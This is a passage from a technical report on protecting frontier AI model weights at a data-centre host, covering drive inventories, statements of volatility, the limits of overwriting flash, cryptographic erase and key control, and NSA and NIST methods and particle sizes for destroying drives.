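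The operating system can also copy weights to a drive. When main memory runs short, it can move some of the contents to a reserved area of a drive, called swap space. vLLM's instructions for one high-speed networking setup include locking the program's memory to prevent this, but a site with a different setup may never have applied the lock. After a crash, the system may also write the contents of memory to a file for engineers to examine. If the server was loading the model at the time, this crash dump can contain a large piece of it. Both kinds of copy may end up on the boot drive, which people tend to assume holds only the operating system. Engineers also send crash dumps to vendors for diagnosis, so the host should have a record of where each one went.

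A customer may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's own material. Full fine-tuning produces a new file about as large as the original, and the training software also saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints. NVIDIA suggests storing checkpoints temporarily on local drives before moving them to shared storage. Five complete versions would occupy 5 terabytes at the hypothetical site. A contract that requires destruction of "the delivered weights" might not clearly cover any of them, although each would be nearly as useful to a thief as the original. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which is of little use without the original model, but staff can merge the two into another full-sized file.

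### Tracking parts by serial number

Once the host knows which parts to list, it has to track each one until disposal. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording when a part enters the environment, when it leaves its last place of use, and when it reaches the sanitization site. If the host makes only the last record, it can prove that it destroyed certain drives, but not that it had no others.

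The entry for a drive should include its manufacturer, model, serial number, type and capacity, the server and slot it went into, and the dates of every move. It should also show whether encryption was on before the drive first held weights, because that affects whether the host can later sanitize the drive by destroying the key.

Suppose a site receives 1,680 drives, installs 1,600 and keeps 80 as spares. Over three years, 50 drives fail and staff replace them with spares. The site should then have 1,600 drives in the machines, 30 unused spares, and 50 failed drives that are either in a locked store or covered by a destruction record. If a technician steals a working drive and replaces it with another of the same model, the total is still 1,680. Staff can detect the theft only by checking serial numbers against the site's list, because one listed drive will be missing and one drive in the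 racks will be unlisted.

Software can do much of this checking. NVIDIA's *E1.S Cache Drive Replacement* shows a command that lists the model and serial number of every drive in a server. The host could use it to check the drives in all 180 servers against its inventory every night. In NVIDIA's sample output, the serial numbers of the four cache drives differ only in the last character. Someone copying such numbers by hand will eventually make a mistake, and Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest scanning the bar codes instead.

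The command cannot detect a spare on a shelf or a drive too damaged to respond, so staff still have to check those by hand. While a drive still works, they should also compare the serial number it reports with the one on its label, since a thief can move a label to another drive. NSA tells its staff to remove labels that show a storage device's previous use or classification before they sanitize it. A site that tracks drives only by its own stickers could then be unable to match them to its records, so it should use the manufacturer's serial number as the main identifier.

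### Reading a statement of volatility

A server has dozens of small memories on its circuit boards that are harder to recognise than its drives. A statement of volatility is a manufacturer's document that lists the memories in a product and says whether each keeps its contents without power. The host can request one from the manufacturer, preferably before buying the equipment, since Chandramouli and Hibbard note that the statement can help a buyer choose hardware that is easy to sanitize. NSA also recommends requesting one, "if available", when staff cannot identify the memory in a device. Because a manufacturer may not provide one, a buyer should make it a condition of purchase.

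Dell's 2021 *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server, is a useful example. It lists each memory's quantity, position on the board, size and purpose, how data gets into it, and whether user programs or the operating system can write to it in normal operation. A reader can start with the memories that are both non-volatile and writable. One of these is an optional internal USB drive, which could hold the whole model if it is large enough, but the statement gives its size only as "varies".

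That shortcut misses at least one part. The server's storage controller has a 4-gigabyte cache for data on its way to and from the drives. If the power fails, the controller copies the cache to a flash chip, which retains the data without power. The statement lists this chip as not writable by user programs, because the controller does the writing. A full cache could leave at most about 0.4% of the weight file there, which is not a working model, but the chip can still hold sensitive data and belongs on the list. Anyone using the statement therefore has to check the purpose of every non-volatile memory, even those marked as closed to user programs.

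The statement also leaves out any optional component that is not soldered to the motherboard. It lists no accelerators, and Dell provides information on such options separately. The host needs further statements for the accelerator boards, which can have their own non-volatile chips, and for the network cards. In NVIDIA's GB300 design, files from shared storage reach the server through a card with its own processor and memory.

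These documents can also contain errors. The XE8545 statement appears to swap the types of two memories on one chip, listing the RAM as "flash" and the flash as "RAM". Layouts also differ, even within one company. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for another server, the PowerEdge XR11, has a column on how to clear each memory, which the XE8545 statement lacks. Where an entry is unclear, the host should treat the memory as non-volatile until the manufacturer confirms otherwise.

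### Swapped drives, spares and lookalikes

Inventories tend to go wrong during repairs. The cache drives in Dell's version of the GB300 server are hot-swappable, so a technician can replace one while the machine is running, and there may be no shutdown in the logs to prompt anyone to update the inventory. A technician might also borrow a drive from one server to test another, then put it on the spares shelf without a label. The next person to find it will probably assume it is new. A host can avoid this mistake by keeping sealed new drives apart from opened ones and treating any opened drive without a record as one that has held weights.

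Similar-looking servers can have different numbers and types of drives. NVIDIA's GB200 server has four cache drives and the GB300 design has eight, so a site with 1,440 cache drives in GB300 servers would expect only 720 if it used the GB200 manual. HPE sells a version of the GB300 system with self-encrypting drives, which may allow cryptographic erase, but the drives in another company's version may lack that feature. The inventory therefore needs the exact model of each drive as well as the name of the server it came from.

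NSA warns that hard disks and solid-state drives can look alike and tells staff to check the manufacturer and model number. This matters most for shared storage, where large hard disks are common. According to NSA, a data-centre hard disk made after 2012 may be a hybrid that also contains flash memory, and one made after 2020 may use heat-assisted recording, in which a laser warms the disk as it writes. Hybrids need extra steps, and incineration is the only method the manual itself approves for heat-assisted disks. In the United States, the label on a heat-assisted disk must include a statement about laser safety standards.

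When staff cannot identify an optical disc, NSA's manual says to follow the rules for Blu-ray, which allow fewer methods than the rules for CDs. The same approach makes sense for a drive with a missing or unreadable label, so the host should give it the strictest treatment that any drive of its kind might need.

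## Erasing drives so they can be reused

Once a host has a complete list of its drives, it can destroy each one or erase it for reuse. Pressure to reuse drives is growing. Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, says that tens of millions are destroyed each year, and Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard (2026), in *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, say that many organisations now find destruction less acceptable. To reuse a drive that has held frontier weights, the host needs an erasure method that reaches NIST's purge level, which overwriting, the most familiar method, usually doesn't reach.

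### Why overwriting fails on flash drives

The traditional way to erase a hard disk is to write new data over the old. Each numbered location corresponds to a fixed place on the disk, so the new data replaces the old, except in damaged areas the disk no longer uses. Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that nobody had publicly shown bulk recovery of data from an overwritten hard disk.

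A flash drive's chips store data in pages, which are grouped into blocks. The drive can write only to an empty page, and it can empty only a whole block at once. When software changes some data, the drive's controller (a small processor inside the drive) writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates its map of where everything is. The old version stays in the chip until the controller erases the block containing it. Wei and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on one drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some files.

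Flash cells also wear out after a limited number of erasures. Controllers therefore spread writes evenly over the chips (wear levelling), and manufacturers build in spare capacity that the user can't address. In the NIST draft's example, a 1,024-gigabyte drive has 900 addressable gigabytes. If a host fills those 900 gigabytes with zeros, the controller chooses which pages receive them, and up to 124 gigabytes of old data can remain elsewhere. A second pass will probably destroy much of the remaining data, because the controller will use some different blocks, but the host can't make it use all of them.

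At the same ratio, a 4-terabyte cache drive at the hypothetical site would have about 550 gigabytes of hidden flash. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6% and 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. At 25%, a single cache drive would have a terabyte of hidden flash, enough to hold the entire weight file. Reading it takes only moderate skill if the drive does not encrypt its data. The team spent $1,000 building a device that reads the chips directly, and thought a simpler version could cost as little as $200.

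Some older policies call for overwriting a drive several times with different patterns. Chandramouli and Hibbard mention as many as 39 passes and advise against the practice because it adds very little protection. Repeated overwriting is also unreliable on flash drives. In the 2011 tests, two passes over the whole drive were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 gigabyte of its original data after 20 passes.

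Erasing only the weight file is much less reliable. Ordinary deletion left between 4% and 91% of a test file's contents on the flash drives, and Wei and colleagues found that none of 13 methods for overwriting single files worked in every case. On one drive, at least 79% of the deleted data survived 100 rounds of overwriting the free space. A host that deletes the model but keeps using the drive should therefore still treat the drive as holding weights.

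### What the dedicated commands do

Many drives have built-in sanitize commands, which tell the controller to erase everything, including areas that software can't reach. According to *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024), a purge also covers the drive's caches and buffers, and the drive accepts no reads or writes until the purge succeeds. Suhler chairs the working group that wrote IEEE 2883, a standard that uses nearly the same categories as NIST but calls the third one "destruct".

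| Technique | What happens inside the drive | Category in IEEE 2883 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple overwrite | New data goes to the locations that software can address | Clear | Old copies can survive in spare flash |
| Sanitize overwrite | The controller writes a pattern to every location, including spare ones | Purge | Slow on large disks, and wears out flash |
| Block erase | The controller empties every flash block | Purge | Does not work on magnetic disks |
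| Cryptographic erase | The controller destroys the key to the encrypted data | Purge | The encrypted data stays on the drive |

A sanitize overwrite suits hard disks, which may make up much of the site's shared storage, but it can be slow. One pass over a 20-terabyte disk that writes 250 megabytes a second would take about 22 hours.

Block erase suits flash because it uses the chip's own way of emptying cells. Afterwards the cells may read as all zeros or all ones, depending on the manufacturer. The erasure also removes the codes the drive uses to detect and correct errors, so an ordinary read may return only errors. This makes it hard to tell an empty drive from a faulty one. Suhler describes a newer feature for drives that use NVMe, the usual interface for data-centre flash. After a sanitize command, the drive can enter a state in which the host can read the cells despite the errors.

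Older commands have misleading names. Hatfield classes "Security Erase Unit", "Format Unit" and "Format NVM" as simple overwriting, because physical copies of the data may survive them. The same goes for TRIM-type commands, which mark data as no longer needed. A host could run a command with "security erase" in its name on all 1,440 cache drives and achieve only a clear. A developer should ask which command the host ran, since words like "wiped" and "securely erased" have no fixed meaning.

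In June 2025, IEEE (2025) released IEEE 2883.1, a 29-page companion that recommends how to use the methods in the main standard. Blancco's *IEEE 2883.1-2025 Explained*, from a company that sells erasure software, stresses that the companion does not replace the 2022 standard. According to BitRaser, another vendor, the companion treats the choice of method as a governance decision and relies on IEEE 2883 for what each method does to the stored data. The companion gives a host a process for choosing between clear, purge and destruct, but a contract should still name IEEE 2883 for the technique itself.

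It should also name the edition of IEEE 2883. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues said that the standard was under revision and that the new version would refer to IEEE 3406 for the requirements on purge and destruct techniques.

### Cryptographic erase step by step

Cryptographic erase is the fastest technique. Chandramouli and Hibbard say it typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. It destroys the encryption key, which makes the encrypted weights left on the drive useless. Its security therefore depends on how well the host has controlled the key over the whole life of the drive.

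Encryption has to be on before any weights reach the drive. A self-encrypting drive encrypts all user data from the start, and the user can't turn the encryption off. With software encryption, an administrator might copy the model to a new server, check that it runs and turn on encryption the next day. The software would then encrypt the visible copy, but the spare flash could still hold unencrypted pieces of the original. NIST's draft rules out cryptographic erase as a purge in this situation unless the host sanitized the drive before turning encryption on. The draft also rules out the method if nobody knows whether the drive held sensitive data earlier, so a missing inventory entry is enough to disqualify a drive.

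A self-encrypting drive may leave some areas unencrypted, such as the space for start-up programs and the drive's own logs. These areas should not normally hold the weights, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise buyers to ask the manufacturer which areas are unencrypted and how the drive sanitizes them.

The host then has to find every copy of the key. Drives often use one key to encrypt the data and a second to encrypt, or "wrap", the first. Destroying only the wrapping key is acceptable if there is no other way to recover the data key. Copies stored outside the drive are a bigger problem. Suppose the host keeps its keys on a server that it backs up every night. If it deletes a drive's key on Tuesday and sells the drive on Wednesday, anyone who has the drive and can restore Monday's backup can read the weights.

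For this reason, NIST's draft advises against relying on cryptographic erase if a drive's keys have been backed up or placed in escrow (left with another party for safekeeping), unless the organisation has high confidence in how and where those keys were stored. For software encryption, which often keeps keys in ordinary files, the draft recommends adding another sanitization method unless the organisation is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

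The two main references differ on cryptographic erase when keys are kept outside the drive. According to Hatfield, IEEE 2883 covers cryptographic erase only if the key exists nowhere but on the drive. According to NIST's summary of its final 2025 text, Chandramouli and Hibbard clarify when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". A host that keeps its keys on a separate server, as Google's customers can, might therefore meet NIST's guidelines but fall outside the IEEE standard.

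Once the host has accounted for the copies, it sends the command and the drive destroys the key, for instance by overwriting it with zeros or random data. A success message doesn't prove that the whole key is gone. NIST's draft includes a sample statement for a fictional "Acme" drive. If this drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location, then reports success as long as everything else worked. A fragment of the key might survive in the damaged spot. Buyers should ask how a real drive handles this error before relying on the message.

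The last step is to record the result, the technique and the tool's version against the drive's serial number. The record should also include where the key had been kept, since nobody can work that out from the drive later.

### How strong the encryption needs to be

An attacker who has the encrypted weights but not the key can try to guess the key. The difficulty depends on the strength of the encryption algorithm or the randomness of the key, whichever is weaker. Hatfield gives a minimum of 128 bits for each. Trying all 2^128 possible keys at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years. But a drive correctly labeled as having 256-bit encryption could have a faulty random-number generator that gives its key only 40 bits of randomness. An attacker who knew about the fault could then try every possible key in under 20 minutes at a billion guesses a second.

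Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. Private hosts would benefit from requiring the same, because they can't inspect the random-number generator themselves.

Chandramouli and colleagues report that a 2025 revision of the IEEE standard for drive encryption limits how much data one key should encrypt. It recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a firm limit of 256 tebibytes. They think most self-encrypting drives may need changes as a result. A full 4-terabyte cache drive with a single key would exceed the recommendation but stay well within the firm limit.

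The encrypted weights stay on the drive, so someone could keep the drive and wait for a better attack. This risk matters less for weights than for secrets like the names of informants, because weights lose value as better models appear.

### When a party sees only virtual storage

A customer that rents cloud storage sees a single volume, but the provider's software spreads the data over many physical drives. If the customer overwrites the volume, the software may write the new data somewhere else, much as a flash controller does, but across a whole data centre. The customer can't identify the drives that held its data, so it can't send them a sanitize command or shred them.

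Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erase may then be the only viable option, and that the destroy method does not apply to virtual storage. They advise organisations to understand their options before storing anything sensitive. For weights, the customer or developer should encrypt the file before uploading it and keep the key out of the provider's ordinary storage. If they upload it unencrypted and turn on encryption later, they lose the option of cryptographic erase.

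The provider may want to sanitize one customer's data while others are still using the same drive. Some drives can encrypt different portions with different keys, so destroying one key affects only one customer. Suhler describes a finer-grained version in which every write command can use its own key. The drive loses these keys when it loses power, and a separate key-management machine holds the lasting copies. Suhler also raises the problem of proving that every copy of a key is gone.

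In its draft, NIST prefers sanitizing a whole drive to sanitizing part of it, because data can end up outside the area where the user expects it. An IEEE guide to sanitizing cloud and virtual storage, IEEE 2883.2, was still under development in January 2026. Until it is published, a developer whose weights are in someone else's cloud storage has to rely on its contract and on good control of the encryption key.

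### Tests of whether the commands work

The best-known test for drives that the host can handle directly is still the 2011 study by Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They filled 12 flash drives with a recognisable pattern, ran the built-in erase command on those that had one, then took the drives apart and read the chips.

Eight of the 12 drives claimed to support the standard security erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the team could not check whether it had destroyed the key. Of the other seven, four erased the data reliably. Two erased it only if their firmware had recently restarted, though they correctly reported when the command failed. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

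That is a failure rate of three in seven, with one in seven failing silently. The true rates may be higher, because the paper is inconsistent. According to a caption to its overwriting results, three of the four successful drives also encrypted their data. If so, reading the chips could not have confirmed the erasure on those three.

The study is old, and the command it tested now counts only as a clear. None of the 12 drives had the newer block erase command, whose specification was still in draft. The results therefore can't show how often purge commands fail on current drives. They do show that a manufacturer can sell a drive that falsely reports a successful erase, which could also happen with newer commands.

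The rate also should not be applied to each of the site's 1,600 drives separately, because drives of the same model and firmware should behave alike. A fault in the cache drives could affect all 1,440 of them. For the same reason, a host can learn a lot about the other drives by giving up a few for testing. Wei and colleagues concluded that users should test each implementation before trusting it. The host could fill two or three cache drives with a test pattern, run the command and have a laboratory read the chips, ideally before the weights arrive.

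A laboratory cannot confirm a cryptographic erase by reading the chips, because they hold meaningless data whether or not the key is gone. Destroying the key and then erasing every block lets the laboratory check at least the second step. The block erase is worth adding for frontier weights because it reduces the harm if the key survived. Hatfield considers an extra clear after cryptographic erase unnecessary, which is true if the drive works properly.

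In November 2018, Meijer and van Gastel disclosed that they could recover all the data on many models of self-encrypting drive without the password. For their paper, *Self-encrypting deception*, they analysed the firmware of several drives from three manufacturers that together made about 60% of the flash drives sold between 2014 and 2018. In some designs, the password did not protect the key at all, because everything needed to decrypt the data was stored on the drive.

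These attacks were on locked drives that still had their keys, so they do not show that cryptographic erase fails. Once a drive has destroyed its data key, a badly designed password check no longer matters. But Meijer and van Gastel also list possible faults that would leave a copy of the key in flash. Wear levelling can leave the old key there after the drive writes a new one, and a drive that saves its working memory before going to sleep could save the key with it. They add that compliance tests do not reveal this kind of weakness, because they check how a drive responds to commands.

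The manufacturers in the study confirmed the problems and were releasing or developing firmware updates for the models they still supported. In 2019 the vulnerability coordinator CERT/CC published a statement from Seagate, which said its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against the attacks. A host should therefore check the exact model and firmware version rather than judge self-encrypting drives as a group.

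Recent tests have less to do with sanitize commands. *SSD Forensic* (2023) reports that nothing was recoverable from a SanDisk drive after formatting, but that most files came back intact after ordinary deletion. Two of the four sets of files were still complete 12 hours later. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) covers 614 cheap USB flash drives sold as new. The researchers recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, or 12%, because the drives contained reused chips that had evidently been discarded without being erased.

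Neither study covers the NVMe drives in AI servers, and there seems to be no recent public test of those drives comparable to the 2011 one. In 2024, Suhler said the IEEE group was exploring a certification programme for sanitization. Two years later, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what counts as "proof" of sanitization as an open question. For now, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer or pay for a test.

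### When erasure is good enough for weights

On an unclassified system, it is reasonable to erase and reuse a drive that has held frontier weights if it meets four conditions:

- The drive still works, and it completes the command without errors.
- The command is one that IEEE 2883 counts as a purge, and the manufacturer says it reaches every area that can hold user data.
- The host, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory has tested that command on the same model and firmware.
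- If the host relies on cryptographic erase, its records show that encryption was on from the first write and account for every copy of the key.

If a drive fails any of these, the host should destroy it. A broken drive fails automatically because it may not respond to commands.

The drive's destination also matters. If it stays in the same guarded building, a thief would need both a flaw in the erasure and a way in. If the host sells it or returns it to a leasing company, whoever gets it can examine it for as long as they like. Hatfield suggests purging drives where disclosure would do moderate harm and destroying them where the harm would be severe. Theft of a current frontier model would severely harm its developer. At an assumed $1,000 each, replacing all 1,600 drives would cost $1.6 million, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. So the developer has good reason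 to ask the host to destroy any drive that would otherwise leave the host's control while the model is still valuable, and to offer to pay for it.

Government advice on AI data is less strict than this. According to Verity Systems, which makes destruction equipment, NSA-led guidance on securing AI data recommends that organisations securely erase drives that held such data when retiring them, following NIST's SP 800-88 standard. That guidance also applies to civilian and private organisations, but NSA has separate rules for its own drives.

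NSA's manual lists no erase command for solid-state drives that have held classified data. The immediate reason is that NSA does not count a drive as sanitized if it still works after a purge, however well the command erased it. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) already required staff to grind solid-state devices into particles of about 2 millimetres or incinerate them, and an NSA (2019) policy refers to the "destructive nature" of the manual's techniques.

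Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* attributes the requirement to studies in which erase commands gave inconsistent results. Cigent is a vendor arguing for a change in the rule, but the explanation fits the 2011 findings. Another reason for the requirement is that a guard can see that a drive has been reduced to dust, but can't tell by looking whether an intact drive has been erased.

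Erasing can still be useful at a classified site. Under the defence checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer, overwriting cannot declassify a drive, but a cleared drive can be reused within its original classified environment. A host could therefore move drives from one project to another without releasing them. It can also cryptographically erase a drive it intends to destroy. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest doing this before sending a drive to a sanitization facility, so that anyone who steals it on the way gets only encrypted data.

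## Destroying drives

A host that can't reuse a drive has to destroy it, and under NSA's rules every retired drive ends up destroyed. Staff have to sort the drives first, because a machine that ruins one kind can leave the data in another kind intact. In its February 2026 manual, NSA gives these methods:

| Type of drive | How it stores data | Methods NSA accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Electric charge in flash chips | Disintegrate in listed equipment, or incinerate above 500°C |
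| Ordinary hard disk | Magnetic patterns on spinning platters | Degauss and then deform the platters, disintegrate in listed equipment, or incinerate above 670°C |
| Hybrid drive | Both | Treat the disk and its circuit board separately, disintegrate the whole drive in listed equipment, or incinerate above 670°C |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Magnetic patterns written with the help of a laser | Incinerate above 670°C |

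"Listed" means that the machine appears on one of NSA's Evaluated Products Lists, which can also specify additional methods.

### Solid-state drives

A disintegrator cuts or grinds a drive into particles. This severs the wiring that the drive uses to find and read its flash cells, though it doesn't remove the charge from them. It also leaves a thief with a very large number of tiny pieces. NSA wants staff to process drives in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, which makes it harder to pick out the pieces of any one drive.

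Flash cells store data as electric charge, which leaks out faster as the cells get hotter. A furnace above 500°C also burns the plastic around the chips. The NSA gives a temperature for drives but no duration. A drive in the middle of a full load heats up more slowly than one at the edge, so the host should ask the furnace operator how they know that the whole load got hot enough.

Degaussing, which erases a disk with a strong magnetic field, doesn't erase flash memory. Solid-state drives don't use magnetic materials to store data, according to an article on a disintegrator in the trade magazine Recycling Today. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in NIST's July 2025 draft that degaussing can leave some devices inoperable without sanitizing them. If the hypothetical site degaussed its 1,440 cache drives, it might end up with dead drives that still had the weights in their chips. A technician who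 plugged one in to check would get no response and might conclude that the method had worked.

### Ordinary and hybrid hard disks

A hard disk keeps its data as magnetic patterns in a thin coating on each platter. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to remove the boundaries between neighbouring bits. The field also erases the marks the drive uses to find its place on the platter, so the drive no longer works.

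A degausser's magnetic field has to overcome the coercivity of the disk's coating, which is its resistance to being remagnetised, measured in oersteds. Recycling Today describes a listed Security Engineered Machinery degausser that produces 20,000 gauss and handles hard disks of up to 5,000 oersteds. In air, one oersted corresponds to one gauss, so the field is about four times that maximum. A disk's coercivity is often missing from its label, and Chandramouli and Hibbard tell users to get it from the manufacturer.

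A knock or a temperature above 48.9°C can permanently weaken a permanent-magnet degausser, and electronic degaussers degrade with use. The NSA therefore requires a test before each session. Without one, staff could run all the site's hard disks through a weak degausser without noticing, because a properly degaussed disk looks the same as one that still holds its data.

Bending the platters afterwards visibly marks the disk as processed and makes the platters much harder to read in another machine. NSA "highly recommended" this step in its 2014 manual and now requires it. The 2014 manual also let staff take a disk apart and erase the platters with a hand-held magnetic wand, but the 2026 edition omits this method. Bending alone is not enough at a classified site because a bent platter keeps its magnetic patterns.

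NSA's furnace temperature for disks is just above 660°C, the melting point of aluminium, a common platter material. That may be why NSA chose it, though the manual gives no reason.

Degaussing alone doesn't erase the flash memory in a hybrid drive. Staff can detach the external circuit board and treat it as a solid-state device, then treat the rest as an ordinary disk. They can't identify hybrids by date, because any disk that a new AI site is likely to have bought is recent enough to be one, so they have to look up each model number.

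### Heat-assisted disks

At room temperature, the coating on a heat-assisted disk resists magnetic change so strongly that the drive has to heat each spot with a laser before writing to it. A degausser doesn't heat the disk, so it has to overcome the coating's full resistance. A furnace avoids this problem because magnetic materials lose their magnetisation above their Curie temperature. For the iron-platinum alloys in these disks, that is roughly 480°C, well below NSA's 670°C.

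NSA's reason for not accepting grinding is less obvious. If a platter holds 3 terabytes across its two sides, a 2-millimetre square holds only about 1 gigabyte per side, much less than the same area of modern flash, so the amount of data on each particle can't be the whole explanation. NSA may simply not have evaluated a machine for these disks, or it may worry that magnetic patterns on a surface are easier to read than charge inside a broken chip.

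Labels are the quickest way to recognise the disks. The safety statement refers to "Laser Notice No. 56" on disks sold in the United States, and reads "Class 1 consumer laser product EN 50689:2021", in one or more languages, on those sold in the European Union. Staff should check for this wording before they remove any labels.

Few data centres have a furnace that reaches 670°C. If the site's 160 shared-storage drives turned out to be heat-assisted disks, the host would probably have to send them elsewhere, and the developer would have to trust everyone who handled them on the way. A host can avoid this by choosing another kind of disk when it builds the site. If it already has heat-assisted disks, it should purge those that still work before shipping them.

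NSA's guidance on microwave-assisted disks is also unclear. Its October 2025 list grouped them with heat-assisted disks as suitable only for incineration (NSA, 2025). The April 2026 list drops them from that entry and does not put them in another. A host that has some should ask NSA rather than assume that an ordinary degausser is enough.

### What the equipment lists leave available

The April 2026 list of hard-disk destruction equipment (NSA, 2026) limits the debris from a disintegrator to a maximum edge length of 2 millimetres. A deformer must bend or punch all of a disk's platters, or press a waffle pattern into them, within 30 seconds. The list includes 20 deformers still in production but no disintegrators. Six months earlier it included one, the GigaBiter GB21.

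A host that has to use listed equipment may grind up an ordinary hard disk, but in April there was no approved machine it could buy to do this. It could still degauss and deform the disk, or burn it. For a hybrid drive, it could separate the parts or burn the whole drive. The host should check the current quarter's list before signing a destruction contract.

A site that already owns a GB21 may be able to keep using it. In its list of expired products, NSA (2023) gave two degaussers an expiry date of April 2027, about four years ahead. But NSA requires the owner of a previously approved machine to replace the whole machine with a listed one if it needs a new critical assembly, such as a set of blades. The site should ask NSA for the GB21's expiry date and plan for the blades wearing out sooner.

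Solid-state equipment has a separate list. Data Security's SSMD-2mm, the machine in Recycling Today's article on disintegrators, reduces solid-state media to particles of 2 millimetres or smaller. The company says NSA has evaluated it. Approval can depend on the type of drive. For the GB21, NSA listed "Solid State Drive" and "Enterprise Solid State Drive" as separate materials. The site's cache drives are enterprise models, so approval for solid-state drives in general may not cover them.

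The size limit has barely changed in a decade. NSA (2016) required solid-state destruction equipment to reduce every memory chip to pieces of 4 square millimetres or less, the area of a 2-millimetre square. Flash chips of that period typically held a few gigabits per square millimetre, and a particle of the same size can now hold several times as much data.

### NIST's advice against shredding

In the 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard said that organisations should avoid shredding and pulverizing storage media "for anything but the lowest security categories of data", citing rising data density and harder materials. The final text seems to keep this advice, which Connolly repeats in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a summary of the final version. Connolly writes for Blancco, which sells erasure software and so benefits when customers distrust shredders, but the summary's wording closely matches the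 draft.

Connolly also quotes the final text, under which degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". Phonecheck, another vendor, interprets the text the same way. Degaussing can still count as a purge when the magnetic field is strong enough for the disk.

NIST's advice seems to contradict that of NSA, which accepts grinding for Top Secret data. This is partly because the two agencies mean different things by destruction. NIST lists disintegration separately from shredding and pulverizing, and doesn't advise against it. NIST gives no particle size for any of these methods, while NSA requires 2 millimetres.

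Piece size matters a great deal when shredding flash storage, because an ordinary commercial shredder may produce pieces 20 millimetres or more across, and a packaged flash chip is often smaller than that. If a 4-terabyte cache drive has eight such chips, each holds 500 gigabytes. A thief could use a device like the one Wei and colleagues built to read a chip that passes between the blades undamaged. A contract that requires "shredding" without specifying a piece size could therefore leave half the weight file on a single piece.

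### How much a fragment can hold

A realistic density for a new flash chip is 25 gigabits per square millimetre. In 2024 Samsung described a chip that stores about 28, although many drives in service have older chips that hold considerably less. At 25 gigabits per square millimetre, a 2-millimetre square holds 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes. That is 1.25% of the 1-terabyte weight file, so 80 such squares could hold all of it.

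This is the capacity of a single die, one thin slice of silicon. Manufacturers often stack 16 dies in a package that is only about a millimetre thick. A particle that kept all 16 together could hold 200 gigabytes, a fifth of the file. Grinding should usually break such a stack apart, but a limit on the particles' edge length doesn't guarantee that it will.

A particle is unlikely to be full of weights, though. A 4-terabyte drive at this density contains 1,280 square millimetres of flash, enough for 320 particles of 4 square millimetres each. If the server spreads one copy of the model over eight drives, each drive has 125 gigabytes of weights, so a particle holds about 0.4 gigabytes on average, or 0.04% of the file. If one drive holds the complete file, the average rises to about 3 gigabytes.

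To rebuild a copy from eight drives, a thief would have to recover and read about 2,560 squares and work out their order. Destroying the site's 1,440 cache drives would produce at least 460,800 squares. Mixing the debris makes the search harder, but the pile would contain 180 copies, so a thief who can't read one piece may find the same data on another.

Encryption can make the data on even an undamaged chip unreadable, as long as nobody can recover the key. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and a self-encrypting drive may store it in flash, so the key could in principle survive grinding on a single particle. Destroying the key before grinding the drive removes most of that risk.

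Physical damage makes recovery even harder because it disconnects the cells on a particle from the circuits that read them. An attacker would have to measure the charge in each cell with something like an electron microscope. Published work of this kind has mostly involved older, flat chips with much larger cells, whereas current flash stacks hundreds of layers of cells inside each die. NSA may know of better techniques, and it doesn't publicly explain how it chose 2 millimetres.

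An attacker who could read every cell on one particle of debris would still recover at most a small part of the weights file, which is useful mainly when complete. Properly ground debris is much less dangerous to a developer than an intact chip in the waste or a drive that never reached the grinder.

### How long 1,600 drives take

If the 160 shared-storage drives are ordinary hard disks, staff can process them quickly. CyberSecTools' *Garner TS-1XT Degausser* lists a 15-second cycle with no cool-down pause, so that machine could degauss all 160 in 40 minutes. A deformer that takes NSA's maximum of 30 seconds per disk would need 80 minutes, and staff can run both machines at once.

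The 1,440 cache drives take much longer. A disintegrator would need 24 hours, or three eight-hour shifts, at an assumed rate of one drive a minute, and 15 shifts at one every five minutes. The 180 boot drives would add three hours at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. A host should ask the vendor for the rate for its own model of drive, since a rate for thumb drives or bare circuit boards would be misleading.

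Handling the drives by hand may take longer than destroying them by machine. If removing a drive from its carrier, scanning its serial number and checking it against the inventory takes two minutes, 1,780 drives will take about 59 hours. The job could easily last one or two weeks, during which hundreds of drives that have held the weights sit loose in crates instead of locked in racks. The host can reduce that risk by removing only as many drives each day as it can destroy that day.

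### How large cloud operators retire drives

The large cloud companies publish outlines of how they dispose of old drives, and Google's is fairly detailed. Staff track each drive by bar code and asset tag from the time Google acquires it. When they retire a drive, they overwrite it with zeros and check that no data remains. If they can't erase it, they store it securely until they can destroy it. A crusher then deforms the drive, a shredder breaks it into small pieces, and the pieces go to a recycler.

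Microsoft says it wipes drives according to NIST's guide. It disintegrates, shreds, pulverizes or incinerates those it can't wipe, and keeps a record of the destruction. AWS says it decommissions storage using techniques from NIST's guide, and that devices that held customer data stay under its control until they are decommissioned.

In all three cases, the outline omits the details that matter for weights. Overwriting with zeros is a weak method for flash, though Google also encrypts stored data by default, which makes leftover fragments much less useful. "Small pieces" could mean 2 millimetres or 20. Following NIST's guide doesn't determine the erase method or the particle size, because Chandramouli and Hibbard now leave such details to other standards. A developer whose model runs in a commercial cloud should ask for the erase command and the particle size in writing. In a classified region,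 the government's stricter rules should replace the company's usual process.

### Reuse or destroy

A host with classified or broken drives has little to decide. The dispute is over working drives on unclassified systems.

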